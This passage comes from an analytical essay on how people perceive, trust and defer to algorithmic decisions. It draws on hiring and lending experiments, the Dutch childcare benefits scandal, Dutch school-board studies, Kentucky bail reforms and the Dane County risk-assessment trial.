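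Demirdag suggests emotion as a possible explanation. Participants rated human decision-makers as more emotional, and these ratings predicted satisfaction better than perceived bias did. But emotion can't be the whole explanation, because people still trusted the human more when the task was only to collect and organise an applicant's data. In that task, they saw no significant difference in bias between the human and the algorithm, and emotion predicted satisfaction no better than bias did.

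### The same mistakes, one applicant at a time

Participants in all these scenarios read a short description of a decision. In *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy* (Mok, Nanda and Anderson, 2023), 179 people instead watched the decisions as they came in, and the result for perceived fairness reversed.

Each participant saw ten loan applicants, five men and five women, along with an assessor's prediction of whether each would repay. The assessor was either a "credit analyst" or a "statistical model". After each prediction, the participant learned whether the applicant had repaid. Eight of the ten had, and the assessor wrongly predicted that four of those eight would not. In the unbiased version, two of the four were men and two were women. In the biased version, all four were women, so the assessor was wrong about every woman who had repaid and none of the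 men who had. Both versions had six correct predictions out of ten, so they differed in bias but not in overall accuracy.

Participants rated the model as less fair than the analyst (*d* = −0.33) and were less willing to have their own bank use it (*d* = −0.53). Ratings of the two were similar at first and differed only after the first mistake. Fairness ratings dropped more for the model than for the analyst when the mistakes affected only women (*d* = −0.43), but the drops did not differ significantly when the mistakes affected both sexes. Overall, participants rated the biased analyst about the same as the unbiased model. Two people who had watched the analyst reject all five women described the analyst as fair.

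These estimates are imprecise because each of the four conditions had about 45 people, but they are hard to reconcile with a general tendency to overlook bias in machines. Some of the difference probably arises because Bigman and colleagues asked whether the screener disliked women, an attitude that is hard to attribute to software, while Mok and colleagues asked whether a particular prediction was fair.

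The feedback probably matters too, as it did in Dietvorst's experiments. Lenders and employers rarely get feedback about the people they turn down, so the conditions under which participants judged the algorithm more harshly are rare in real lending and hiring.

Other comparisons fall between these results. Boston University's *Can the Bias in Algorithms Help Us See Our Own?* describes nine experiments with more than 6,000 people, some of whom rated Airbnb listings from hosts with distinctively African American or white names. Participants saw as much bias in algorithms' decisions as in other people's. In *Human vs Machine*, 50 human resources professionals rated a biased promotion recommendation more favourably for rationality, objectivity and fairness when it came from an AI. This agrees with the AeonTech result, but the sample was very small.

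### Women who choose the algorithm

People who expect prejudice from a human have a better reason to prefer a machine. Pethig and Kroenung (2022), in *Biased Humans, (Un)Biased Algorithms?*, tested this preference in three studies with 1,107 participants. In the first, unemployed women had an incentive to choose carefully who would evaluate their chances of finding work. Some chose between an algorithm and a man, and others between an algorithm and a woman. Those offered a man chose the algorithm more often. The same pattern appeared in an imagined job application and in a career development setting.

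The algorithm was the same in both conditions, so the women were reacting to the man. Pethig and Kroenung attribute the choice to "relative algorithmic objectivity", the gap between how objective the algorithm and the human seem. That gap can widen because people trust the algorithm more or the human less, and only the second was part of this experiment. Bigman, Yam and colleagues, in *Threat of racial and economic inequality increases preference for algorithm decision-making*, report a related pattern in medicine, where Black and low-income patients have reason to fear unequal treatment.

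Whether the women chose well depends on the tool. Pethig and Kroenung cite a system at Austria's public employment service that scored unemployed people on their chances of finding work, which is almost the same task as in their first study. It predicted lower chances for women than for men with the same characteristics. A woman who chose such a system to avoid a prejudiced man could have received a lower score because she was a woman, and she would have had no person to suspect of bias.

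According to *Like Human, Like Algorithm* (2026), the existing evidence conflicts on how groups at risk of discrimination react once they know that an algorithm has treated them unfairly.

### Changing the objectivity itself

Most of these experiments change the decision-maker's label from "human" to "algorithm", which changes participants' beliefs about its skill, feelings, malice and impartiality all at once. Hardly any have varied perceived objectivity while holding the other beliefs constant, which is necessary to isolate its effect.

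Schenk's survey experiment with Swiss students is an exception. Every scenario described an AI that decides, without human involvement, whether to convict someone of an assault that caused minor injuries. One sentence stated whether the AI always reaches the same verdict on the same events, and another whether it can empathise with the accused and the victim. Most students rated all four combinations, which produced 3,007 judgments of whether it was right to let the AI decide.

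Consistency raised approval by 0.26 points on a five-point scale, and empathy raised it by 0.45. Since the decision-maker was an AI in every version, a general liking or dislike of machines cannot explain either difference. The students valued mechanical objectivity for its own sake, but less than empathy. The effect of empathy was nearly twice as large among students who cared a lot about their relations with other people as among those who cared less. This fits Demirdag's finding that people want feeling from whoever decides about them, and it may explain why a reputation for neutrality has not made algorithms popular.

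Schenk's scenarios contained no biased verdict, so they cannot show whether consistency leads people to excuse bias. They also varied consistency, which is not the same as impartiality. A stronger test would reuse the AeonTech case and vary whether the specialist follows a fixed checklist, as the algorithm does. If people excused the specialist with the checklist as readily as the algorithm, the cause would be the fixed rules rather than the machine.

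### Outrage without obedience

These studies support well the claim that people feel less outrage when an algorithm discriminates than when a person does. They only partly support the claim that people see less bias. That tends to hold when people read a summary of the outcome, but it reversed when they watched the errors happen. None shows that people follow a biased algorithm more than a biased person, because no participant had to accept or reject a recommendation about somebody else. Participants' statements about trust mostly suggest they would follow the algorithm less, but such statements are weak evidence about behaviour. Investors in Musso's experiments, for example, preferred human advisers but followed the AI just as much.

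Reduced outrage can keep a biased tool in use even if the officials who work with it override it freely. Rejected applicants who see no prejudice have less reason to complain, and a jury that sees none has less reason to find the company liable. The company is then under little pressure to examine the software.

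## Dutch civil servants and the childcare benefits scandal

In most of the hiring experiments, participants judged a decision that someone else had made. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) asked Dutch citizens and civil servants to make the decision themselves, with the help of a score from an algorithm or from human experts. The civil servants took part in February 2021, a few weeks after the Dutch government had resigned over the childcare benefits scandal. For years, the tax authority had wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded that they repay large sums.

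Many accounts of the scandal blame an algorithm, but the official reports support them only in part. *System failure in the digital welfare state* (Bouwmeester, 2023) describes an anti-fraud policy "based on a risk-detection algorithm" that wrongly treated an estimated 26,000 people as deliberate frauds. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc present the scandal as a real case in which officials followed a biased score because it matched a stereotype.

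### What the risk model did

The Dutch state pays part of parents' childcare costs in advance, and the tax authority's benefits office checks the claims. In 2013 the office began using a risk model to choose which applications its staff would check by hand. The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) described the model in its 2020 report *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* ("The processing of the nationality of childcare benefit applicants"). The model learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications. It compared each new application with these examples on several dozen indicators, such as the distance between home and childcare, and gave it a score from 0 to 1. Staff checked the applications with the highest scores but could not see which indicators had raised the scores.

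One indicator was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Documents show that the model used this indicator from March 2016 to October 2018, and the tax authority said the model had used it since 2013. Not being a Dutch citizen raised an applicant's score but could not make it high without other indicators. The model counted anyone with a Dutch passport as Dutch, although Alon-Barkat and Busuioc write that an algorithmic prediction singled out victims for their ethnic origin or dual nationality.

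Nationality has some bearing on entitlement because foreigners qualify only if they live in the country lawfully, but the benefits office's model had no indicator for lawful residence. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens concluded that the office could have used less intrusive information and that the nationality indicator was discriminatory. In *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), it fined the finance minister €2.75 million for the office's unlawful data processing.

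A high score required staff to review an application, but not to refuse it. They could then withhold payment and ask for documents. If the documents were in order, the office paid the benefit, including arrears.

Officials also used nationality without the model. A separate team looked for organised fraud, usually at childcare agencies, after tips from the police and other bodies. According to the tax authority, the team sometimes looked up risk scores for background but did not use them to choose cases. In 2014, the benefits office pulled the records of every Ghanaian national who had claimed a benefit, including 6,047 people who had claimed childcare benefit. The search began with a tip about false deductions by 120 to 150 people, in tax returns filed from one internet address. The data protection authority could not establish why the search had grown so wide.

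In *Hadden de werkwijzen van de Belastingdienst/Toeslagen discriminerende effecten?* ("Did the benefits office's working methods have discriminatory effects?"), the Dutch human rights institute (College voor de Rechten van de Mens) later compared how often these methods affected parents of foreign and of Dutch origin.

| Selection method or label | Times more often for parents of foreign origin, 2014 | Same, 2018 |
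|---|---|---|
| Risk model | 8.39 | 5.74 |
| Rule selecting high benefit amounts | 5.60 | 3.52 |
| Organised-fraud team | 16.10 | (team disbanded) |
| Label of "intent or gross negligence" | 6.99 | 5.08 |

The model's disparity was large, but the fraud team's was almost twice as large. Even a simple rule about high payments, which didn't refer to nationality, had a strongly unequal effect. These ratios don't show what caused the disparities. The institute treated them as grounds to presume indirect discrimination, and the tax authority could then try to rebut that presumption in individual cases.

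### Why a check could ruin a family

The consequences of a check depended on rules unrelated to the model. *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a Dutch House of Representatives inquiry, describes an "all or nothing" approach in which one missing signature or unpaid contribution could cost parents the whole year's benefit. Suppose a family received €12,000 and failed to pay €600 of its share of the costs. The benefits office would reclaim the full €12,000, rather than the €600 that a proportionate rule would require. If officials also labelled the parents malicious or grossly negligent, the family could not get a repayment plan adjusted to its income and would owe €500 a month for two years.

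The law was inflexible and had no hardship clause, but it did not require "all or nothing". The benefits office chose that approach after the government's own lawyer had advised in 2009 that the office could reduce the benefit instead. The country's highest administrative court upheld the choice until October 2019. Managers also had a financial reason to be strict, because the office received €25 million for extra checks and had to recoup it every year by awarding fewer incorrect benefits. Senior officials accepted action against whole groups of parents because they assumed, without data, that 80% were in the wrong.

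Dutch News' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) reports that courts removed 3,104 children from affected families. The number of victims is disputed. The government compensated 44,000 people, but NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) cites a Dutch newspaper's report, based on unnamed insiders and internal documents, that at least 20,000 of them were not victims. The finance ministry replied that it could not tell without reassessing every file.

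The model therefore influenced who was checked, but the rules and the courts determined how much a parent had to repay after a mistake. An official who did not trust the score would still have reclaimed the full €12,000 after finding the unpaid €600. Showing that officials trusted the score would require evidence that they treated flagged applications more harshly than identical ones without a flag.

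The 2020 inquiry can't show how much harm the score did, because parliament had excluded risk profiles that used nationality from its remit. A later inquiry by the Dutch House of Representatives, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law", 2024), did cover them. It found that agencies had made the harm worse by passing on unsubstantiated risk scores, but it still held the government, parliament and the courts jointly responsible.

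### Choosing a teacher to dismiss

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested deference more directly. Participants acted as members of a Dutch school board, which can include parents and other lay people. The board had hired three teachers on trial and could keep only two. For each teacher, participants saw a personnel officer's short written evaluation and a score from 1 to 10 predicting her future performance. Some read that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the scores, and others that consultants had. Both groups read that the scores had proved 95% accurate.

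The three scores were 4, 6 and 8. The teacher with the 4 always had a good or mixed written evaluation, and one of the other two had the bad evaluation, so participants had to disregard either the scores or the evaluations. The researchers counted participants as following the score if they dismissed the teacher with the 4.

| Participants | Number | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the consultants' score |
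|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens, February 2020 | 605 | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Citizens, March 2020 | 904 | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| Civil servants, February 2021 | 1,345 | 4.8% | 8.6% |

Most people in every group dismissed the teacher with the bad written evaluation. Citizens did not follow the algorithm significantly more or less often than they followed the consultants. In the two citizen experiments combined, the 95% confidence interval for the algorithm label's effect on adherence ran from a decrease of about 2 percentage points to an increase of about 4. That range excludes an effect close to the 18-point label effect in Glickman and Sharot's experiment with faces.

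One likely reason is that the algorithm and the consultants had the same record of accuracy, whereas Glickman and Sharot's human adviser was an ordinary participant. Equal accuracy should remove any effect of the label that comes from believing a machine is more competent, but not any that comes from believing it is more impartial. The result favours the competence explanation, although the experiment did not measure how impartial participants thought each source was.

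The measure was also rather insensitive. In the first experiment, 11.2% of those who saw the algorithm's scores dismissed the third teacher, who had neither the lowest score nor the worst evaluation. Only slightly more, 11.5%, dismissed the teacher with the lowest score, a 4. Some of the people counted as following the score may therefore have chosen for other reasons, which would make a small label effect harder to detect.

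Automation bias is well documented among pilots and clinicians. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that these groups defer to automation because they use reliable systems every day, and expect that officials may also defer more once they have worked with systems that perform well.

### A Moroccan surname

In the March 2020 experiment, the researchers also tested selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it matches a stereotype one already holds. For half the participants, the teacher with the 4 had a typical Dutch surname. For the other half, her surname was El Amrani, which is common among Dutch people of Moroccan descent, a group others often stereotype negatively. The researchers analyzed responses from the 792 participants of Dutch descent, then repeated the test with 1,203 civil servants of Dutch descent.

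| Participants and source of the score | Dismissed the teacher with the 4: Dutch surname | El Amrani |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens, algorithm | 10.6% | 11.6% |
| Citizens, consultants | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| Civil servants, algorithm | 5.9% | 2.7% |
| Civil servants, consultants | 10.7% | 7.1% |

Overall, 12.3% of citizens dismissed El Amrani and 8.6% dismissed the teacher with the Dutch name, though both had the same score. This difference is weak evidence of selective adherence. It is significant on a one-sided test (*p* = 0.042), which counts only differences in the predicted direction, but not on a two-sided one (*p* = 0.083). The researchers had registered the prediction in advance, so the one-sided test is defensible. Even so, the result depends on about 14 more people dismissing El Amrani than the rate for the Dutch name would predict.

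Nearly all of the difference came from participants who saw the consultants' scores. Among those who saw the algorithm's scores, the difference was one percentage point. The two differences were not significantly different, so the experiment doesn't show that the algorithm reduced discrimination, but it also doesn't support the idea that the algorithm made it worse.

### Why the civil servants answered differently

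The civil servants followed the algorithm significantly less than the consultants, and they were less likely to dismiss El Amrani than the teacher with the Dutch name (5.0% against 8.3%, *p* = 0.020). Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made them more alert to discrimination and to the dangers of algorithms. About a third of the respondents mentioned the case when asked for an example of algorithms in government.

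A small sample can't explain the reversal, because low statistical power tends to hide a real difference rather than produce a significant one in the opposite direction. Chance is also unlikely to explain the contrast with the citizens. If the surname had the same effect in both groups, a gap this large would occur about four times in a thousand. The citizens' result may still have been a false positive, in which case the scandal had no selective adherence to remove, and only the civil servants' leniency towards El Amrani needs explaining.

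The civil servants were also older than the citizens (55 on average, against 47), more often male, and more likely to have higher education (71% against 49%). Among the citizens, the effect of the surname did not vary significantly with age, sex or education, which counts somewhat against these differences as an explanation for the two groups' different results. Professional training could still matter, but Alon-Barkat and Busuioc cite other research that found discrimination among trained officials.

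The civil servants may also have given the answers they thought they should give, and this possibility is harder to dismiss. The survey reached them through a government-linked panel just after a scandal about government discrimination, and one Moroccan name among three teachers would have been easy to notice. The survey promised anonymity, but people may want to appear fair even to themselves. Heightened awareness would strengthen this motive too, so the two explanations overlap. They have different implications for real decisions, because an official who only wanted to look fair in a survey might go back to old habits.

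The researchers' main evidence for the awareness explanation is a comparison between civil servants who had known that public bodies used algorithms and those who had not. Among the 498 who had not known, 6.9% followed the algorithm and 8.8% the consultants, a non-significant difference. Among the rest, the gap works out at roughly 5 points. This fits a reaction to the scandal, although people who follow news about algorithms may have distrusted them already. The comparison does not cover the surname, so there is less reason to attribute the civil servants' treatment of El Amrani to the scandal. Surveying a new group of citizens in the same month would have helped to separate the effect of the scandal from the effect of being a civil servant.

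### A score as permission

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc had expected algorithms to make selective adherence worse. They reasoned that an algorithm's neutral appearance could "give permission" to people to act on their prejudices, because a decision that follows a calculation looks less like prejudice. On this view, officials can use the machine's apparent objectivity as an excuse even if they don't believe it is neutral, so long as other people might.

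The citizens' answers fit a simpler account better, one that requires no special trust in machines. Someone who already doubts a Moroccan-Dutch teacher may accept any respectable document that supports that doubt, whether the score comes from a consultant or an algorithm. However, the experiment was a poor test of whether people use an algorithm's score as an excuse, because the participants were anonymous and did not have to justify their answers to anyone. An official who must defend a decision to a manager or a court has more reason to rely on a score that looks impartial.

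If officials use scores in this way, a high override rate is little evidence that they treat groups equally. Fewer than one in ten citizens followed the consultants' score, yet they followed it twice as often against El Amrani. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc cite a similar pattern among judges in Kentucky, who overrode low risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Removing nationality from a model would not prevent this, because an official can apply the same score more strictly to one group than to another. Warning officials that algorithms can be biased would not help much either if they never relied on the algorithm's neutrality. An agency would have to compare how often its staff accept the same score for different groups.

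## Bail recommendations in Kentucky

Kentucky's bail judges are elected, so unlike the anonymous participants in the Dutch experiments, they can lose their jobs over a decision that turns out badly. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides the terms on which the defendant can leave jail to await trial. The judge can require no money or set money bail, which the defendant must post before release. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes the case of Keith White, who faced drug, traffic and gun charges in 2018. The judge set bail at $7,500, which White could not pay, and he spent 83 days in jail before his trial. Kentucky bans commercial bail bonds, so defendants cannot pay a company to post bail for them.

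In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2025), the economist Alex Albright studied Kentucky bail decisions from 2011 to 2013. A court employee called a pretrial officer interviewed each defendant and phoned a judge within 24 hours of booking. The judge heard about the defendant and the alleged offence, and decided within a few minutes.

The officer also calculated a risk score by adding points for 12 yes/no questions. A new charge while another case was pending added seven points, for example, and a previous felony conviction added one. The total ran from 0 to 24, but the officer told the judge only the level: low (0–5), moderate (6–13) or high (14–24). The tool was a checklist based on a statistical analysis of past Kentucky cases, much simpler than what most people now mean by AI.

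### How a score became a recommendation

Kentucky's House Bill 463 took effect in June 2011, after a decade of sharp growth in the number of people behind bars in the state. The Advocate, a publication for Kentucky's public defenders, called the mandatory use of a "research-based, validated assessment tool" the law's most significant advance. Under the Kentucky Revised Statutes' *Pretrial release and bail options* (2011), a court "shall order" the release of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without payment, but for moderate-risk defendants it must also consider extra conditions such as drug testing or GPS monitoring. The law set no such default for high-risk defendants.

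Albright calls this a recommendation because judges could easily depart from it. They only had to give the pretrial officer a reason, which could be as short as "flight risk".

A risk score does not imply any particular decision. About 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, yet judges had been releasing only 32% of defendants without money bail. To match that practice, the legislature would have had to recommend release for scores below 4. It chose scores below 14 because it wanted fewer people in jail. The recommendation therefore strongly favored release, but nobody has shown that this was an error. Kentucky tests whether judges follow a recommendation that conflicts with their own habits, but not whether they follow one known to be biased.

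### Separating the recommendation from the score

Agencies usually introduce a score and a recommendation together, which makes it hard to tell which of them changed people's decisions. Kentucky introduced the score first. Albright analysed about 131,000 initial bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013, when the score's formula stayed the same. She left out offences for which the new law required police to stop making arrests, because including them would have changed the mix of defendants.

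After June 2011, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points from a base of 31%. The share hardly changed for high-risk defendants, who got no recommendation. Judges could already learn the risk level, so the recommendation should have made no difference if they used the tool only for information.

The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. Judges who had ignored it now received new information as well as a recommendation. To estimate how much this mattered, Albright compared defendants just below and just above each boundary between risk levels.

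| Boundary | What differs across it | Extra release without money bail just below it, before the law | Same, after the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low/moderate (5 and 6 points) | Risk label | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 |
| Moderate/high (13 and 14 points) | Risk label and, after the law, the recommendation | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 |

At the lower boundary, the recommendation is the same on both sides, so only the label can explain the difference in release. The label had 80% as much effect before the law as after it (7.9/9.9), from which Albright infers that judges had already been using it in about 80% of cases. The change of 6.2 points at the upper boundary therefore combines the effect of the recommendation, $R$, with the effect of the label, $L$, in the remaining 20% of cases:

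$$R = 6.2 - 0.20L$$

The label's effect at this boundary can be at most 8.1 percentage points (6.5/0.80), which puts the recommendation's effect, $R$, between 4.6 and 6.2 percentage points. Judges released without money bail 16% of defendants who scored 14, so the recommendation raised lenient decisions in these marginal cases by roughly 30–40%. An earlier version of the paper, Albright (2024), estimated the increase at about 50%, and McKay repeats that figure. The newer range is less certain than it looks because Albright had less than three months of data from before the law.

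Albright also ran a check that avoids this arithmetic, looking at people arrested for misdemeanours who had no risk points. Judges hardly needed a tool to recognise these defendants as low risk, but the share released without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

Adding the 15-point increase to the base of 31% gives about 46%, so judges still set money bail in more than half of the cases where the law recommended against it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from the wider research that risk tools have had at most modest effects on judges, who override them frequently. But judges in Kentucky changed their decisions considerably even though they rejected most of the recommendations, so frequent overrides do not by themselves mean a small effect.

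### Cover against blame

Like Surden, Albright thinks that judges use a tool as cover, and in Kentucky the recommendation made leniency safer. Releasing someone who then commits a crime is a visible mistake, while jailing someone needlessly is not. In her model, judges care only about the damage to their reputation, and they set money bail when

$$p \times B > q \times D$$

where $p$ is the chance that the defendant will offend or miss court if released, $B$ is the blame the judge would then face, $q$ is the chance that money bail will keep the defendant in jail, and $D$ is the cost to the judge of detaining someone.

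Suppose $p$ is 0.2, $q$ is 0.5, $B$ is 3 and $D$ is 1. The expected blame for release is 0.6 and the expected downside of money bail is 0.5, so the judge sets money bail. If the judge can shift a third of the blame to the legislature, $B$ falls to 2 and the expected blame falls to 0.4. The judge then releases the same defendant, even though their estimate of the risk hasn't changed.

The direct evidence for this motive is anecdotal. Albright cites reports of New York judges saying in court that they released people only because the law forced them to. She also cites a Milwaukee district attorney who faced calls for removal over low bail for a man who went on to kill. Critics complained that the bail was inconsistent with the risk assessment. These cases suggest that recommendations affect who gets blamed, but they don't show that Kentucky's judges changed their decisions for that reason.

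Judges may simply have felt obliged to follow the law, which used the word "shall". The frequent overrides suggest that many did not feel strictly bound, but the increase in leniency could have come from those who did. Studying a purely advisory recommendation would help separate the effect of legal duty from that of protection against blame.

Belief in the tool's neutrality is a less likely explanation. The tool and its risk levels were the same in May 2011 as in July, so judges who trusted it as impartial already had reason to follow it before the law changed. That trust might help to explain why a defendant labelled "low" did better than one who scored a single point higher and was labelled "moderate", but it does not explain why the recommendation had a separate effect.

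However, the tool's reputation may have made it more useful as the kind of excuse that Alon-Barkat and Busuioc had in mind. A judge can probably defend a release more easily by citing a "research-based" assessment than by citing the legislature's wish to empty the jails. A state could test this by attaching the same release recommendation to a plain list of offences in some courts and to a risk score in others. If judges followed the recommendation just as often with the list, the score's scientific image would not be adding to its influence.

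Older research suggests that judges follow bad recommendations even when no sophisticated tool is involved. Albright cites a 2012 study of sentencing guidelines by Bushway, Owens and Piehl, in which people had sometimes miscalculated the recommended sentence. These errors, both too high and too low, affected the sentences that judges imposed.

Elections also test the blame explanation, because judges have more to fear from a mistake just before one. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024) found that judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then soon returned to normal. Pretrial misconduct changed little. Belief in the tool's neutrality is unlikely to explain this pattern, since there is no clear reason for it to change around an election. But a judge who wanted to look tough might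 also detain more high-risk defendants at that time, with or without a recommendation. The study is therefore better evidence that public scrutiny affects judges than that they use the tool to avoid blame.

Ozer and colleagues found that an algorithm's advice did not reduce the public's blame of a judge. This may not contradict Albright's explanation, because Kentucky's judges could point to a law, whereas the judge in Ozer and colleagues' story had only advice.

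### How the effect faded

Megan Stevenson, a legal scholar and economist, had studied the same reform in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). According to The Intercept (2020), the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the tool became mandatory. The increase then gradually shrank, with judges "going back to their prior ways", as Stevenson put it. She also found that the law changed how judges set bail much more than it changed how many people they released. This is plausible because dropping money bail frees only those who could not have paid it.

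Albright's estimate of 15 points is an average over the two years after the law, so the effect cannot have vanished within a few months in her sample. Judges may have lost confidence in the protection the law gave them, or paid it less attention as it became familiar. Either way, a study that covered only the first few months would have overstated the reform's long-run effect.

### Equal scores and unequal outcomes

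The 2024 version of Albright's paper also includes an analysis of race that the 2025 version omits. Before the law, judges released low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail at similar rates, 31.2% for white defendants and 29.8% for Black defendants. The recommendation raised these rates by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 for Black defendants. This racial gap opened even between defendants with identical scores.

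Differences in scores explain only part of the statewide gap. Black defendants averaged 6.4 points and white defendants 5.3. If judges had followed every recommendation and set money bail for everyone else, Black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to avoid money bail, but the actual gap was 9.3 percentage points.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc likened the behaviour of Kentucky's judges to selective adherence, but Albright's results mostly point to another cause. When her analysis allowed for differences in how each judge responded to the recommendation, three quarters of the racial difference disappeared and the rest was not statistically significant. Most of the gap arose because judges who saw more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation for everyone. A judge's response was about 4 points smaller for every 10 percentage points more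 Black defendants in their caseload. Stevenson had likewise found no remaining change in racial disparities once she allowed for different trends across courts.

This can happen without any judge treating two defendants differently. Suppose two judges see 1,600 defendants, all with a score of 8 and recommended for release without money bail. Before the reform, both judges released 30% of defendants on those terms. Afterwards, Judge A releases 50%, while Judge B still releases 30%.

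| | White defendants | Released without money bail | Black defendants | Released without money bail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A (overrides 50%) | 900 | 450 | 100 | 50 |
| Judge B (overrides 70%) | 300 | 90 | 300 | 90 |
| Total | 1,200 | 540 (45%) | 400 | 140 (35%) |

Each judge treats white and Black defendants identically, but the reform has created a racial gap of 10 percentage points because most white defendants appear before the judge who responded to it.

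Albright suggests that judges in more racially mixed places expect a lenient recommendation to protect them less from political criticism. Her data fit that idea but can't establish it, because the link between a judge's response and the racial make-up of the caseload was not statistically significant after she controlled for whether the county was rural. Something other than race may explain why judges in more populous counties responded less.

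Reviewing judges one at a time for unequal treatment would miss most of this gap. A state would also have to compare override rates between courts and ask why the courts that see the most Black defendants override the recommendation most often.

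## Judges who override risk scores in Wisconsin, Virginia and New York

Kentucky introduced its recommendation in every court at once, so Albright had to infer its effect by comparing decisions before and after the law. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers could measure a tool's effect more directly, because chance determined whether the judge saw the tool's output. Virginia and New York City have had no such experiment, but their records show which defendants judges treat more leniently or harshly than a tool suggests.

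### A trial that withheld the score in half the cases

In Dane County, a court commissioner acts as the judge in bail decisions. Defendants either deposit cash or sign a promise to return to court, called a signature bond. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court staff calculated the Public Safety Assessment for every case. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) explain in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* that staff gave the judge the printout if the case number was even and withheld it if the number was odd. A clerk assigned the numbers in sequence and prosecutors could not influence them, so the two groups of defendants were alike on average.

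The printout gave one score for the risk of missing court and another for the risk of a new crime, each from 1 to 6. It also flagged any elevated risk of violence and recommended either a signature bond or cash bail. The judge could ignore the recommendation. The judge always had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and lawyers sometimes added details about the defendant's record, job or family.

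Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the trial. The judge's decision matched the tool's recommendation in 75.5% of cases where the judge saw it and 69.9% of cases where the judge did not. Seeing the recommendation therefore raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0). Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give a figure of 70% for decisions made with the tool, which is closer to the 69.9% found without it.

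The change looks larger as a share of disagreements. Showing the recommendation reduced them from 30.1% of cases to 24.5%, a drop of nearly one in five.

### Error rates that did not change

Ben-Michael and colleagues counted two kinds of error. A judge can give a signature bond to someone who then misses court or commits a crime, or demand cash from someone who would have done neither. Researchers cannot observe the second kind directly, because they never see how a defendant who was asked for cash would have behaved on a signature bond (the selective label problem).

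Random assignment avoids this problem because both groups should contain about the same share of defendants who would have caused no trouble. If more of these defendants received signature bonds in one group, fewer must have faced cash bail there. Researchers can therefore estimate the difference in unnecessary cash bail between the groups without knowing the total in either.

In the counts published by Imai and colleagues, 211 of 943 defendants in cases decided without the tool received a signature bond and went on to commit a new crime, while 494 received one and did not. With the tool, the figures were 202 and 503 out of 948. The share of defendants who were released and then committed a crime was 1.1 percentage points lower with the tool. The share who were released and did not was 0.7 points higher, so unnecessary cash bail must have fallen by the same amount. The total error rate was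 about 1.7 points lower with the tool, but the margin of error on this simple calculation is roughly 7 points in either direction. The fuller analysis by Ben-Michael and colleagues also found no significant change in errors about new crimes, violent crimes or missed court dates.

The tool recommended cash bail more often than the judge imposed it (36% of cases versus 25%). Ben-Michael and colleagues estimated that following every recommendation would have led to substantially more unnecessary cash bail, especially for non-white defendants. They got a similar result when they gave the same information to Llama 3, an open language model from 2024.

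Whether a harsher tool is biased depends on how bad each kind of error is. Someone who thinks a missed court date is far worse than needless cash bail might accept many more demands for cash. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore tried giving unnecessary cash bail from a hundredth to a hundred times the weight of the other error. No weighting clearly favoured the tool over the judge, though some comparisons were inconclusive. This brings Dane County closer than Kentucky to a field test with recommendations that err in a known direction.

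*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), a summary of the final report on the full trial, states that 28% of defendants committed a new crime when the tool was available and 27% when it was not. Time in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either. The researchers offer two tentative explanations. Defendants with high scores misbehaved only modestly more often than those with low scores, so the tool may have provided little useful information. Bail may also have had little effect on behaviour. The researchers estimate that the choice of bail would have changed the conduct of only about 5% of defendants, so even a perfect tool could have improved little.

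### What the null result can rule out

The trial makes a large effect on errors in Dane County unlikely, but it does not show that the judge ignored the tool. If the tool changed 6 decisions in every 100, the error rate could move by at most 6 points, even if every change was right, and it would not move at all if half the changes were right and half wrong. The increase in agreement, which was statistically significant, is better evidence about deference than the error rate.

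The trial may also have underestimated the tool's influence, because the same judge handled cases with and without it. A judge who learned from the printouts which facts raised a score could have applied that knowledge in cases without one, making the two groups look more alike. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) shows that trials which randomise cases give biased estimates if people come to rely on a tool more, or tune it out, as they use it. Only 51 of the 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance it reviews dealt with such changes. Imai and colleagues tested for spillovers between cases in Dane County and found none, but they acknowledge that their test may have been too weak to detect them.

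The trial also cannot show whether the recommendation's machine source influenced the judge, because the judge never received the same recommendation from a person. The six-point shift could reflect trust in the tool's accuracy, belief in its impartiality, or the convenience of having a default.

### Leniency for the young in Virginia

Virginia introduced a risk assessment tool for sentencing in 2003, mainly to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac examined its effects in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024). They found that judges responded to the scores by giving longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, but they found no robust evidence that this reduced reoffending.

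Part of the explanation is that judges were systematically lenient towards young defendants, who reoffend more often and therefore get higher scores. This leniency may not have been a mistake about risk, since courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence because they consider young people less culpable. A judge can accept a forecast and still override the recommendation, because punishment has purposes other than preventing future crime.

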